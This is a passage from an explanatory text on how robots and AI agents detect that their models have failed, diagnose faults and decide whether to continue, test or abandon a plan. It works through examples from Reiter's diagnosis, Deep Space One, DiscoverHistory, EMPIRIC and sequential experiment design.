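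The search works only if the robot limits what counts as a region. If any set of attempts could be a region, the robot could group its six failures wherever they occurred, and every record would seem to contain a hazard. Mendoza and colleagues avoid this by using simple shapes in a feature space they choose beforehand. The features matter too, because a robot that recorded only the time of each attempt could not detect that the failures share a location.

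Even after the monitor finds the region, the six failures could come from gravel, a faulty sensor or an opponent at the junction. Mendoza (2015), in *Adaptation from Sparse Observations through Detection and Correction of Model Anomalies*, accepts this uncertainty and aims to improve a robot's predictions "without needing to understand why" they failed. The monitor also learns only from actions the robot happens to take. It doesn't make the robot deliberately explore places where its model might be wrong, which Mendoza left to later work.

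### Combining different monitors

No single check covers every failure, so a robot can run several at once. In *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, Fernandez and Simmons (1998) arranged an indoor robot's monitors in layers. General monitors cover unanticipated situations, and more specific ones let the robot react quickly to known problems.

*A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) describes a system that lets designers write their expectations in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. A designer could require, for example, that whenever a robot's battery runs low, the robot reaches a charger within ten minutes. Such a rule can cover the robot's surroundings as well as its actions, and can apply throughout a plan, not only between steps.

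The ideas behind triangle tables are still in use. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a 2026 blog post named after the 1972 paper, describes a method for making plans rather than monitoring them. The method uses regression and replaces specific objects with variables, as PLANEX did. According to the post, policies learned this way outperform the best existing planners.

A robot whose neural network turns camera images directly into movements may have no list of preconditions or effects to check. A monitor for such a robot would have to learn what normal execution looks like, as Fox and colleagues' monitor did, or count how often the robot succeeds in different situations, as Mendoza and colleagues' monitor did.

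## How does an agent find out which part of its model failed?

A robot can know that its attempts keep failing at the third junction without knowing why. *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems* (Levine, 2012) describes a block-stacking robot that can tell its user it can't put one block on another because something is already on top. The message gives the condition that stopped the plan, but not what caused it or whether it will happen again. To choose a remedy, the agent needs a *diagnosis*, a set of faulty assumptions or hidden events that would explain the discrepancies.

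### One failed prediction, many suspects

A prediction usually depends on many assumptions at once. Suppose that assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply that the robot will reach a waypoint, and it doesn't. Logic then tells us only that

at least one of A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all our beliefs about the world in 1951. Philosophers call it the *Duhem–Quine problem*.

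In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice had to work out which part of their model had failed. Uranus was drifting away from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted one, so he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the deviation with a new theory of gravity. An agent whose plan is failing must likewise decide whether its model is missing an object or has a wrong rule.

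When outcomes are partly random, the agent has reason to look for a faulty assumption only after a test has made luck an implausible explanation. Even then, the test may have raised a false alarm, in which case there is no fault to find.

### From conflicts to diagnoses

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gave a general method, now called consistency-based diagnosis, for finding the components that may have failed. The designer describes in logic how each component behaves when working normally. The method first assumes that every component is normal. If this contradicts what the agent observed, the method looks for the minimal sets of components that the agent could treat as abnormal to remove the contradiction.

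Suppose a robot's map shows a wall 8 metres ahead. Before the robot moves, its range sensor measures the distance as 12 metres. The robot then runs its motor for ten seconds at 1 metre per second, and its bumper, which we assume is reliable, touches nothing.

If the motor works and the map is right, the robot should have hit the wall after eight seconds. It didn't, so at least one of them is at fault. Reiter calls a set of components that can't all be normal a *conflict set*, a concept he credits to Johan de Kleer. Here the bumper produces the conflict set {motor, map}, and the sensor reading produces {map, sensor}. The motor and sensor don't conflict with each other, because the robot could have stopped 2 metres short of a wall 12 metres away.

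Every diagnosis must include at least one member of each conflict. A set that does so is a *hitting set*, and it is *minimal* if removing any member would leave a conflict without one. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. The search for them works like this:

1. Take one conflict, such as {motor, map}, and try blaming each member in turn.
2. Blaming the map also deals with {map, sensor}, so {map} is a diagnosis.
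3. Blaming the motor leaves {map, sensor}, so add either the map or the sensor.
4. Discard {motor, map}, because it contains {map}, which is enough on its own. Keep {motor, sensor}.

Reiter's published version of the search could miss some diagnoses, which Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson corrected in a later note.

The method leaves the robot with two explanations. Either the map is wrong, or the motor is slow and the sensor reads too far. De Kleer and Brian Williams, also in 1987, ranked such explanations by probability. If components fail independently, the prior probability of an explanation is the product of the failure probabilities of its faulty components and the probabilities that the others work. Suppose the motor has a 1% chance of being faulty, the map 2% and the sensor 3%.

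| Faulty components | Accounts for both conflicts? | Minimal? | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor only | No | – | – |
| Sensor only | No | – | – |
| Map only | Yes | Yes | 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 1.92% |
| Motor and sensor | Yes | Yes | 0.01 × 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.03% |
| Map and sensor | Yes | No | 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.06% |
| Map and motor | Yes | No | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.02% |

A wrong map alone is about 65 times as probable as a faulty motor and a faulty sensor together. De Kleer and Williams then adjust each candidate's probability according to how well that candidate predicts the measurements.

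The diagnosis with the fewest faults isn't always the most probable. If an old motor has a 20% chance of being faulty and the sensor has a 30% chance of being dirty, both faults together are about five times as probable as a wrong map. Multiplying the two chances can also underestimate the probability of both faults if they could have the same cause, such as a dust storm.

### What the method takes for granted

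The method can only find faults in the components on its list. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists only if the observations are consistent with the system description, which includes everything the designer didn't mark as open to doubt. If the error is in that description, the method either finds no diagnosis or names a component that works. Suppose the robot's wheels were spinning on gravel, which its model doesn't include. The description doesn't limit how a faulty motor behaves, so a faulty motor would account for the missing distance.

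Bad luck can cause a similar misdiagnosis. If chance failures lead the robot to conclude that its motor and map can't both be fine, every diagnosis must blame at least one of them, even though neither is at fault.

NASA tried this kind of diagnosis in space in May 1999. Livingstone, a program by Williams and Pandurang Nayak, ran on the Deep Space One spacecraft as part of the Remote Agent, a system that planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities. Livingstone's model listed each component's normal states and the ways it could fail. A valve, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The program compared sensor readings with the predicted effects of each command, and used any mismatches to search for the most probable combination of component states. It could then look for commands that would restore the lost function.

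Engineers simulated three faults. The Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and switched to a control mode that didn't need a stuck thruster. A real fault also occurred when a timing error in the Remote Agent's own software froze the plan, and the ion engine kept running after it should have stopped. Engineers on the ground found the cause. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware, so it could not represent this fault.

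### Diagnosing the steps of a plan

In the 2000s, the researchers Nico Roos and Cees Witteveen applied the method to plans by treating each step as a component. If a step goes wrong, the agent stops relying on the step's expected effects and on anything it predicted from them.

Suppose a robot must load a box at a depot, drive to a bay and unload the box there. The robot reaches the bay, but the box doesn't end up on the bay floor. The drive worked, so either loading or unloading failed. Unloading failed if the box is still on the robot, and loading failed if it is still at the depot.

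Roos and Witteveen also look for causes behind the failed steps, such as broken equipment. Suppose three steps in a plan use the same gripper, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail independently is one in a million. If one gripper in 1,000 is broken, a broken gripper is 1,000 times as likely to explain the three failures. The agent should then repair the gripper, because repeating the steps won't help.

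### Explaining failure by an event nobody saw

Sometimes every step of the plan was correct and something else interfered. In May 2005, the Mars rover Opportunity moved less than its operators expected as it crossed a dune. They couldn't fully observe the ground around it, but they concluded that it was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) presents an algorithm for inferring unobserved causes like this from unexpected results.

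DiscoverHistory keeps a history of what the agent has observed and done, and of the events it believes have happened. An event occurs automatically as soon as its preconditions are true. When a new observation contradicts the history, the algorithm picks one contradiction and tries three kinds of repair:

- Add an event that would have changed the fact in question.
- Remove an event it had assumed, and choose a precondition of that event that must have been false.
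- Change a hidden fact about the starting situation.

A repair can create new contradictions, so the algorithm repeats the process until none are left. It also adds any events that the revised facts would have triggered and rejects histories in which an event has no cause. It prefers the explanation that needs the fewest changes.

Suppose a rover tries to drive from location L0 to L1, but its next observation shows it still at L0. Its history contains the event "rover moves to L1", which can't be right. If the algorithm removes that event, it has to explain why the move didn't happen. One precondition of the move was that L0 has no pit. The rover can't see pits, so the algorithm can change this assumption. If there was a pit at L0 from the start, the history is consistent with the observation, and the rover can plan to dig itself out.

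Molineaux and colleagues compared an agent that used DiscoverHistory to explain surprises with one that also replanned after every surprise but didn't look for an explanation. In one set of problems, three rovers crossed a six-by-six grid with hidden sand, pits and wind that could confuse a compass. In the other, satellites had to photograph targets despite fuel leaks, motor faults and exploding stars that could damage their instruments. Over 25 random problems of each kind, explanation raised the share of goals completed from 65.3% to 78.7% for the rovers and from 52.5% to 76.0% for the satellites. Both agents reached every rover goal when there were no hidden hazards, but when each hazard had a 30% chance of being present at each location, the agent with explanations completed 50% more goals.

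At first the agent assumes there are no hidden hazards, because planning for every possible pit would take too long and a rover that expected pits everywhere might never move. It also acts on one explanation at a time, although several may fit equally well. If later observations contradict that explanation, it can revise the history again.

### Learning about an unknown hazard

DiscoverHistory could infer the pit because its model already described what pits do. A robot whose model doesn't include gravel needs to learn a new kind of event. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes FoolMeTwice, an agent built to do this.

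FoolMeTwice first tries to explain a surprise with known events. If it can't, it adds a *patch* to the history, meaning an unspecified event that changed one fact at about that time. Each patch adds 10 to an explanation's score and each ordinary repair adds 1, and the agent picks the explanation with the lowest score. It therefore prefers up to nine ordinary repairs to a single patch.

The patches show roughly when the unknown event occurred, but not why. To find the cause, the agent compares the situations in which the event could have started with all the situations in which it didn't occur. It searches for conditions that were true at least once around each patch but never in the other situations. In an example based on *The Princess Bride*, the agent learns that a character who stands on sandy ground will start to sink. It adds this rule to its model and uses it in later plans. If the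 rule later leads to wrong predictions, the agent can drop it and learn a new one.

The closest test to the gravel problem is MudWorld, where a robot crosses a six-by-six grid and each location has a 40% chance of being muddy. Mud halves the robot's speed, but the robot's model doesn't include this effect. The robot can't see mud, but it receives a signal when it is next to some. In a second test, a satellite breaks its lens if it photographs an object that is too bright. Repairing the lens takes ten times as long as turning to a new target.

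Molineaux and Aha measured how long FoolMeTwice took to complete 25 test scenarios before and after training, and repeated the experiment ten times in each domain. After one training scenario, it was significantly faster than with its original model. Within five, it had achieved more than 90% of the improvement that a complete model would allow.

But both hazards were deterministic. Mud always slowed the robot, so a few examples were enough to find the rule. Molineaux and Aha say their results don't extend to random events, other agents' choices or conditions that depend on numerical quantities. FoolMeTwice may also infer an unknown event because its search ran out of time before finding a known one. If the observations are ambiguous, it may accept a wrong explanation based on known events and miss the chance to learn. Molineaux and Aha later extended DiscoverHistory to domains with several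 agents.

### Changing the model's rules

When a plan fails, planners usually make a new plan with the same model. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* that this treats the failure as the result of noisy sensor data or a rare event. Replanning is sensible after bad luck but doesn't help if the model's rules are wrong, so their system, HYDRA, changes the rules.

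HYDRA's model has a separate rule for each process, such as a ball's flight under gravity or its bounce off a wall. Several monitors compare observations, changes in the environment and the agent's performance with HYDRA's predictions. If the differences are large enough, HYDRA searches for changes to the model that would explain the results. Mohan and colleagues used HYDRA to build agents for a pole-balancing task, a version of the game Angry Birds and a task in Minecraft. They report that the agents adapted to certain types of change after a few interactions. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) similarly limit their claim of quick adaptation to "a class of novelties".

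Separate rules can make a fault easier to find, but two different changes may still fit the same data. Suppose a robot throws a ball at 45 degrees and 10 metres per second. With normal gravity and no air resistance, the ball should travel 10.2 metres before returning to the height it was thrown from, but it travels only 8 metres. Either gravity is 28% stronger than the model assumes, or the throwing arm is 11% too slow. Both explanations predict the same distance for every speed the robot might choose, so measuring more distances can't separate them. Timing the flight can, because the ball stays in the air for 1.13 seconds if gravity is stronger and 1.28 seconds if the arm is slow. A robot that records only where the ball lands might change its rule for gravity and then mispredict how everything it drops will fall.

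*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting an agent write new mechanisms into its model. It uses a language model to extend a physics simulator that covers motion and contact but not effects such as glue, wind or boiling water. Before each action, the agent writes down the outcome it expects, for example that two glued blocks will rise together. Afterwards, it checks this outcome against its current beliefs, which allow for sensor noise. If the expected outcome is more likely false than true, the plan stops. The agent can then revise the plan, gather more information, adjust the model's numerical values or edit the simulator's code.

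The agent edits its model's code when no choice of values explains what it saw. Suppose two glued blocks come apart on one lift and hold together on the next, even though they looked the same both times. The agent can add a hidden variable for how long the blocks have been touching, and a rule that bonds them after a certain time, which it estimates from its observations.

Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC and six other versions of the agent in five simulated domains, with five runs in each. All used Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. A run counted as a success only if the agent solved every training and test task.

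| Agent | Successful runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Agent given the correct physics | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |
| EMPIRIC without the supplied parameter fitting | 20 |
| Agent with no simulator supplied | 16 |
| Agent that writes its own model without the base simulator | 16 |
| Agent given the scene and physics engine | 14 |

Uncertainty mattered most in a task where the agent had to release balloons to lift a box to a certain height. It couldn't undo a release, and a balloon burst if it hit the ceiling. EMPIRIC solved all five runs, while the version without parameter fitting solved two and the version without explicit uncertainty solved three. In all five failed runs, a balloon burst. In one, the agent trusted a simulation that predicted only 15 millimetres of clearance, although earlier predictions had been off by more than that.

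On a real robot, EMPIRIC used two gusts from a fan to estimate the wind's force and the masses of two dominoes. It then predicted that one domino would knock the other 10.1 centimetres, give or take 2.3, and the measured distance was 9.9.

No experiment removed only the outcome checks from the agent, so the results don't show how much those checks contributed. The learned simulators are also deterministic, and Liang and colleagues leave random dynamics to future work. In an environment with randomness, the agent could mistake an unlucky outcome for evidence that its model is missing a mechanism.

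Some agents don't diagnose the failure. The robot in LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer's *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (2020) follows its planner until something unexpected happens, then uses a policy learned from expert demonstrations in the places where its model failed. This can complete the task, but it requires demonstrations and doesn't correct the model.

### Do language models work out what changed?

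Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how language models respond when a computer environment no longer works as expected. They started with tasks that a capable model had solved, then changed the environment to make an assumption behind its solution false. For example, if the solution wrote to a folder, they might make that folder read-only. They kept the new task only if the original solution failed and the model could still find another.

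Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53% on the easiest of the three task sets, from 64% to 38% on the next, and from 56% to 40% on the hardest. Part of this drop is expected because the changed tasks require extra work. But the models recovered a substantial share of the lost performance when the instructions stated what had changed, without any advice on what to do. The agents had often seen evidence of the change without working out its cause. Weaker agents tended to repeat failed approaches and give up early.

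### Blaming the wrong part, or fitting noise

An agent that looks for rules in a short record can easily find false ones. Suppose the robot's original model is right, and its six failures in ten attempts were bad luck. The robot also recorded 100 irrelevant yes-or-no facts about each attempt, such as whether the sun was out, each as likely to be true as false. The chance that a given fact, or its opposite, holds in all six failures and none of the four successes is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. The chance that at least one of the 100 facts fits this pattern is 18%. If a rule can combine two facts, the robot should expect to find about 1.5 rules that fit its record perfectly by chance.

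New attempts soon expose such a rule, because it predicts each outcome correctly only half the time and has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five in a row right. The robot should therefore test a new rule on attempts it didn't use to find that rule. A penalty for each new rule, like the one in Mendoza and colleagues' region search, also helps, provided the model includes luck as an alternative explanation.

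An agent might avoid these risks by ignoring explanations and learning only from outcomes. *Policy-gradient* methods in reinforcement learning do roughly this by making all the choices in an episode more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. Such an agent can't be misled by a false theory of what went wrong, because it doesn't use one.

The drawback of learning from outcomes alone is that the agent learns from luck as well as from mistakes. If a card player makes the best possible move and loses to an unlikely card, learning from the outcome makes the player less likely to repeat a good move. A player with a sound model of the game would check whether another move would have been better given what they knew at the time and, if not, change nothing. An agent can also use its model to decide where to look for evidence, such as wheel slip on gravel.

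This argument assumes that the model is good enough to assign blame correctly, which is in doubt after a stall. If the robot's model doesn't include gravel, the robot may blame its motor, then its battery, then its map, and have a plausible explanation each time. One safeguard is to judge each explanation by how well it predicts new results. This is better than giving up any model that keeps producing poor results, however good its explanations sound, because that would also discard correct models after enough bad luck.

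Testing a repair also takes time. Suppose severe gravel has cut the robot's success rate to 0.4. After about 12 attempts, the robot rejects its model, blames the motor and switches to a spare. If it treats the repaired model as new and again waits for odds of 100 to 1 before rejecting it, it will need about another 12 attempts to find out that the motor wasn't the problem, leaving only six of its 30 attempts.

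The robot can find out sooner if it keeps considering the other diagnosis. If it gave gravel and a faulty motor equal probability when it changed the motor, two failures in a row would raise the probability of gravel to 90%, though reaching that level would take about six attempts on average.

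## Should the agent continue, test or give up the plan?

After its ten attempts, the robot gives gravel a probability of 32%. The right choice depends both on that probability and on what else the robot could do with the 20 attempts it has left.

Suppose there is a detour. Reaching it uses up four attempts, but each of the other 16 then succeeds with probability 0.75, whether or not there is gravel on the present route. The detour is therefore worth 16 × 0.75 = 12 waypoints. If p is the probability of gravel, staying on the route to the end is worth

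20 × ( 0.8(1 − p) + 0.4p ) = 16 − 8p,

which is 13.5 waypoints at 32%. The robot should stay. The two choices break even when the probability of gravel is 50%.

The right decision also depends on how many attempts the detour uses and how many are left, so it can change without any new evidence about the ground. If the detour used one attempt instead of four, it would be worth 14.25 waypoints, and the robot should choose it over staying on the route, even though its model is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. With the original detour and only eight attempts left, the robot should stay on the route even if it is certain of gravel, because staying is worth 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 waypoints and the detour only 4 × 0.75 = 3.

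### What a test is worth

Suppose the robot can also stop and examine the ground, and that this test is always right. If it costs one attempt, 19 are left. On firm ground, the robot stays and expects 19 × 0.8 = 15.2 waypoints. On gravel, it takes the detour and expects 15 × 0.75 = 11.25. With the unrounded probability of gravel, 31.5%, the average is

0.685 × 15.2 + 0.315 × 11.25 = 13.96.

That is about half a waypoint more than staying without a test. If the test uses two attempts, the average falls to 13.17, and the robot should not test. Even a test that used no attempts would raise the average only to 14.74, so the *value of information* here, the expected gain from knowing the answer before choosing, is about 1.3 waypoints. With eight attempts left it would be zero, because the robot would stay whatever the answer.

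This comparison slightly undervalues staying, because it assumes that the robot ignores its later results. Each attempt is also a weak test for gravel. If the next one fails, the probability of gravel rises to 58%, and if it succeeds, the probability drops to 19%. We can find the best rule by working backwards from the last attempt. After one failure, the robot should try again even though 58% is above the break-even point, because it can still switch later. After two failures in a row, the probability is 81% and the robot should take the detour.

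| What the robot does | Expected waypoints from the last 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Takes the detour now | 12.00 |
| Pays two attempts for a perfect test | 13.17 |
| Stays to the end, whatever happens | 13.48 |
| Stays, but switches when its results justify it | 13.94 |
| Pays one attempt for a perfect test | 13.96 |
| Tries once more and pays one attempt for the test only if that fails | 14.02 |

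A robot that pays attention to its ordinary results therefore gains almost nothing from running a perfect test immediately. It does best to keep working while it only weakly suspects that its model is wrong, and to test when that suspicion grows.

### Choosing what to test

The tests available to an agent can differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) reviews a rule for choosing among them that Chernoff published in 1959. At each step, the agent provisionally accepts the hypothesis that best fits its results so far. It then chooses the test with the highest information number, which is the average evidence per step for that hypothesis against its main rival. It stops when the rival's probability is about as small as the loss from running one more test divided by the loss from a wrong decision.

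Suppose the robot can photograph the ground or brake hard. A photograph shows loose stones half the time on gravel but only 1% of the time on firm ground. Braking ends in a clean stop half the time on firm ground but only 1% of the time on gravel.

| Test | Nats of evidence if there is gravel | Nats of evidence if the ground is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Hard braking | 0.64 | 1.61 |

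Under Chernoff's rule, a robot that considers gravel more likely than firm ground should take photographs, because one picture of stones would nearly prove it right. This robot puts the probability of gravel at 32%, so it should brake instead. In both cases, the robot looks for the result that would best confirm what it already believes. A clean stop confirms firm ground only because it is so improbable on gravel, so the rule conflicts less than it seems to with the usual advice to try to refute one's theory.

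When there are several rival explanations, the agent has to consider the one that would take longest to rule out. Suppose one test provides 1 nat of evidence per step against gravel and none against a weak battery, and another does the reverse. If the agent only repeated one of these tests, it could never rule out one of the rivals. Choosing between them at random with equal probability provides half a nat per step against each on average, so Chernoff's rule allows such mixtures. If the tests take different amounts of time or other resources, the agent compares the evidence per unit of resource used.

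Chernoff proved that the rule's total expected cost approaches c × ln(1/c)/I as c shrinks, where c is the cost of an experiment and I is the best information number available. Any procedure that does better in some states of the world does worse by an order of magnitude in others. His proof covered finitely many hypotheses, and Albert (1961) extended it to infinitely many in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*.

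The guarantee is for agents that can run many experiments that each use few resources. Chernoff points out that his rule relies as heavily on a guess based on a few observations as on one based on many. If the early guess is wrong, the agent may start with experiments that reveal little about the true state. A robot with 20 attempts left may never get past these early experiments.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a rule that takes all the hypotheses into account from the start. It measures the agent's uncertainty by the *entropy*

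H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all the hypotheses are equally probable. The agent chooses the test that leaves the lowest expected entropy. For fault-finding, de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, use the same rule to decide which part of a machine to measure next. They look only one measurement ahead, because comparing every possible sequence of measurements would take too long.

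Suppose the robot's explanations for its stall are gravel (40%), a weak motor (30%), a failing battery (20%) and a faulty sensor (10%). With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1.85 bits. Three checks are available, all perfectly reliable:

| Check | Chance of a positive result | Expected fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fault in the motor or battery? | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| Is there gravel? | 40% | 0.97 bits |
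| Is the sensor faulty? | 10% | 0.47 bits |

The electrical check is expected to reduce entropy the most because it splits the probability evenly. But entropy counts all uncertainty equally, including uncertainty that doesn't affect what the agent does next. Suppose the robot would take the detour if there is gravel and return to base for any other fault. The gravel check would then settle the decision, whereas a negative electrical check would leave both gravel and the sensor as possibilities. A robot that knows what it would do in each case should therefore compare the expected values of the tests, as in the detour example.

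Expected entropy can also be hard to calculate. *Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation* (Zheng, Rish and Beygelzimer, 2012) studies systems with many components whose faults and test results depend on one another, such as computer networks. Finding the best set of tests is intractable in general, and even the most informative next test is hard to compute exactly. Zheng and colleagues use an approximation that they found very effective at diagnosing faults in networks.

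In theory, Chernoff's rule is better than the entropy rule in the long run, because looking only one step ahead isn't always optimal. But Chernoff reports simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot in which Box and Hill's approximate version of the entropy rule did better. The tasks were to find the odd coin in a group and to match three populations to three known averages, with enough observations to reduce the error rate to about 5%. Chernoff's rule seemed to fall behind early because it concentrated on uninformative experiments. For an agent on a short plan, these simulations are more relevant than the long-run theorem.

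### When to give up reward for information

An agent can sometimes learn as fast as possible without giving up any reward. Chernoff describes a player with two slot machines who knows both success rates but not which machine has which. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, the player does best by always choosing the machine that is currently more likely to have the higher success rate.

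Usually the most rewarding action is not the most informative. The change-detection methods described earlier let the agent follow its normal policy until an alarm sounds, which can take a long time if that policy produces little evidence. Banerjee and colleagues add a lower threshold, so that the agent begins testing before it is ready to give up its model:

1. While the evidence of a change is below the lower threshold, the agent follows its normal policy.
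2. Between the thresholds, it follows the policy with the highest information number, even at some cost in reward. If the evidence falls back below the lower threshold, it returns to its normal policy.
3. Above the upper threshold, it switches permanently to the best policy for the changed environment.

The robot's best behaviour in the earlier table followed the same pattern. It tried again at 32% and ran a test at 58%. At 81%, with 18 attempts left, taking the detour would be slightly better than testing again.

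Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop where stock is ordered each day. Each unit cost 1 to buy and 5 to store, and each lost sale cost between 100 and 300. Demand averaged two units until it rose, which had a 1% chance of happening at each step. The table gives average costs over 1,000 runs. The third column gives the cost when the time of the change is known. Costs are higher when it isn't known, and the last column shows how much of that extra cost the second threshold saved.

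| Storage space | Cost of a lost sale | Change known | One threshold | Two thresholds | Extra cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 43% |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 37% |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 29% |

The gain was largest where the normal policy's information number was furthest below the best possible. In the first row, the normal policy had 2.56 nats and the best possible was 8.45, while in the last row they were 1.61 and 1.72. The two-threshold method also had slightly lower costs than an approximate planner that weighed reward against information at every step, and it needed much less computation. However, the shop knew the exact distribution of demand before and after the change, and the researchers tuned the thresholds for each case.

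Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, removed the assumption that the shop knows these distributions. Their agent learns a policy by trial and error, records its usual income and watches for a lasting shift. In every version of the problem they simulated, keeping the storeroom full detected a change fastest, because once the shop sells out, the agent can't tell how many more customers would have come.

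When average demand rose from 2 units a day to 4, a shop with full shelves took 19 days to detect the change, compared with 175 for one that followed its learned policy. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, the delays were 96 and 228 days. False alarm rates were about 1% or below in both cases. Full shelves are expensive, so the agent filled them only when it had begun to suspect a change. In the simulations, this approach earned more overall than detection with a single threshold.

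### When a test could do permanent harm

So far, a test has at worst wasted some attempts or money. Suppose the robot can examine the ground only by driving hard onto a slope. If there is gravel, this wrecks the robot with probability r and ends the plan. The one-attempt test is then worth 13.96 − 3.55r waypoints. It beats staying to the end only if r is below 13%, and staying and watching the results only if r is below about 0.5%. These limits count only the lost waypoints, so they would be lower if the robot had other work to do afterwards.

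Here the robot knows what could go wrong and how likely it is. An agent that doesn't know this faces a harder problem, because it may have to take an action to discover that it is fatal. Researchers call an unrecoverable mistake a *trap*. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it picks the left-hand action with probability x, its chance of ending up in Hell is x if that action leads there and 1 − x if the other one does, so in at least one of these cases the chance is 50% or more. Worst-case planning doesn't help, because both actions have the same worst case.

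As a result, no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in every environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this holds even when the agent considers only finitely many environments. Most algorithms with proven guarantees avoid the problem. Some assume that the agent can always get back to any state, or that someone resets it periodically. Others have guarantees that cover only how well the agent does after its mistakes, so an agent that has done itself irreversible damage still scores well if it then does the best it can.

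A *safe fallback action*, such as stopping or returning to base, gives a modest guarantee. If the agent faces Heaven or Hell but can decline to choose and receive half of Heaven's reward, it can be sure of that half. For this to work, the designers must already know that the fallback is harmless wherever the agent might use it (stopping is safe in a car park but not on a railway crossing), and the agent must be able to reach it in time.

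The other main response is to let the agent ask someone who knows more. In Heaven or Hell, a single truthful answer is enough. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves an upper bound on regret for an agent that can hand some of its decisions to an adviser, even in environments with traps. The result covers a finite set of possible environments, each with a finite number of states.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, because success in other rounds can't make up for a catastrophe. An agent that is 99% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. They first show that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

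The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary task without danger. If it does, the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero as the task gets longer. So if an agent could learn a type of behaviour when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn it when some mistakes are fatal, provided it can ask the mentor for help.

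These guarantees apply to long tasks, and a robot with 20 attempts left may have to ask about most of those attempts. They also depend on the adviser's knowledge. If gravel is as new to the operator as it is to the robot, the operator may be just as confidently wrong. Still, asking suits a stall particularly well, because the robot often needs to ask only one question, about a place where its results already suggest that something is wrong.

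### How often should an agent reconsider?

The calculations in this section take time, and an agent that repeats them after each step may get little else done. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that this is why people form intentions. Someone who has decided to take the nine o'clock train can book a hotel and arrange to meet a friend, because the journey is settled. If the traveller reconsidered the decision every few minutes, neither arrangement would be worth making. An intention also gives the traveller less to think about, since it rules out any option that conflicts with the journey.

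Sticking to a plan has drawbacks when circumstances change. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan, but it can't know when that is without reconsidering. Computer scientists therefore study simpler policies. A *bold* agent completes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world to compare such policies experimentally, and described it in 1990 in *Introducing the Tileworld*. A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and its world, for example by making the world change faster. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for an agent to manage its deliberation depends largely on its environment.

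In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld without tiles, where an agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. The world kept changing while an agent was planning. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured each agent's score as a share of the highest possible score.

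In worlds that changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones spent time reviewing plans that were still sound. The cautious agents tended to do better in worlds that changed fast, because they noticed when a hole had vanished and took advantage of new ones, while the bold agents kept heading for holes that no longer existed. The longer planning took, the more an agent lost by being cautious.

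A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an agent reconsiders every k steps at a cost of c. At each step there is a probability h that the plan becomes obsolete, after which the agent loses d per step until it next reconsiders, an average wait of about k/2 steps. The total cost per step is

c/k + hdk/2,

which is lowest at k = √(2c/(hd)). If reconsidering costs 0.2 waypoints, the plan becomes obsolete with probability 2% per step and an obsolete plan loses 0.4 waypoints per step, the agent should reconsider about every seven steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should reconsider twice as often.

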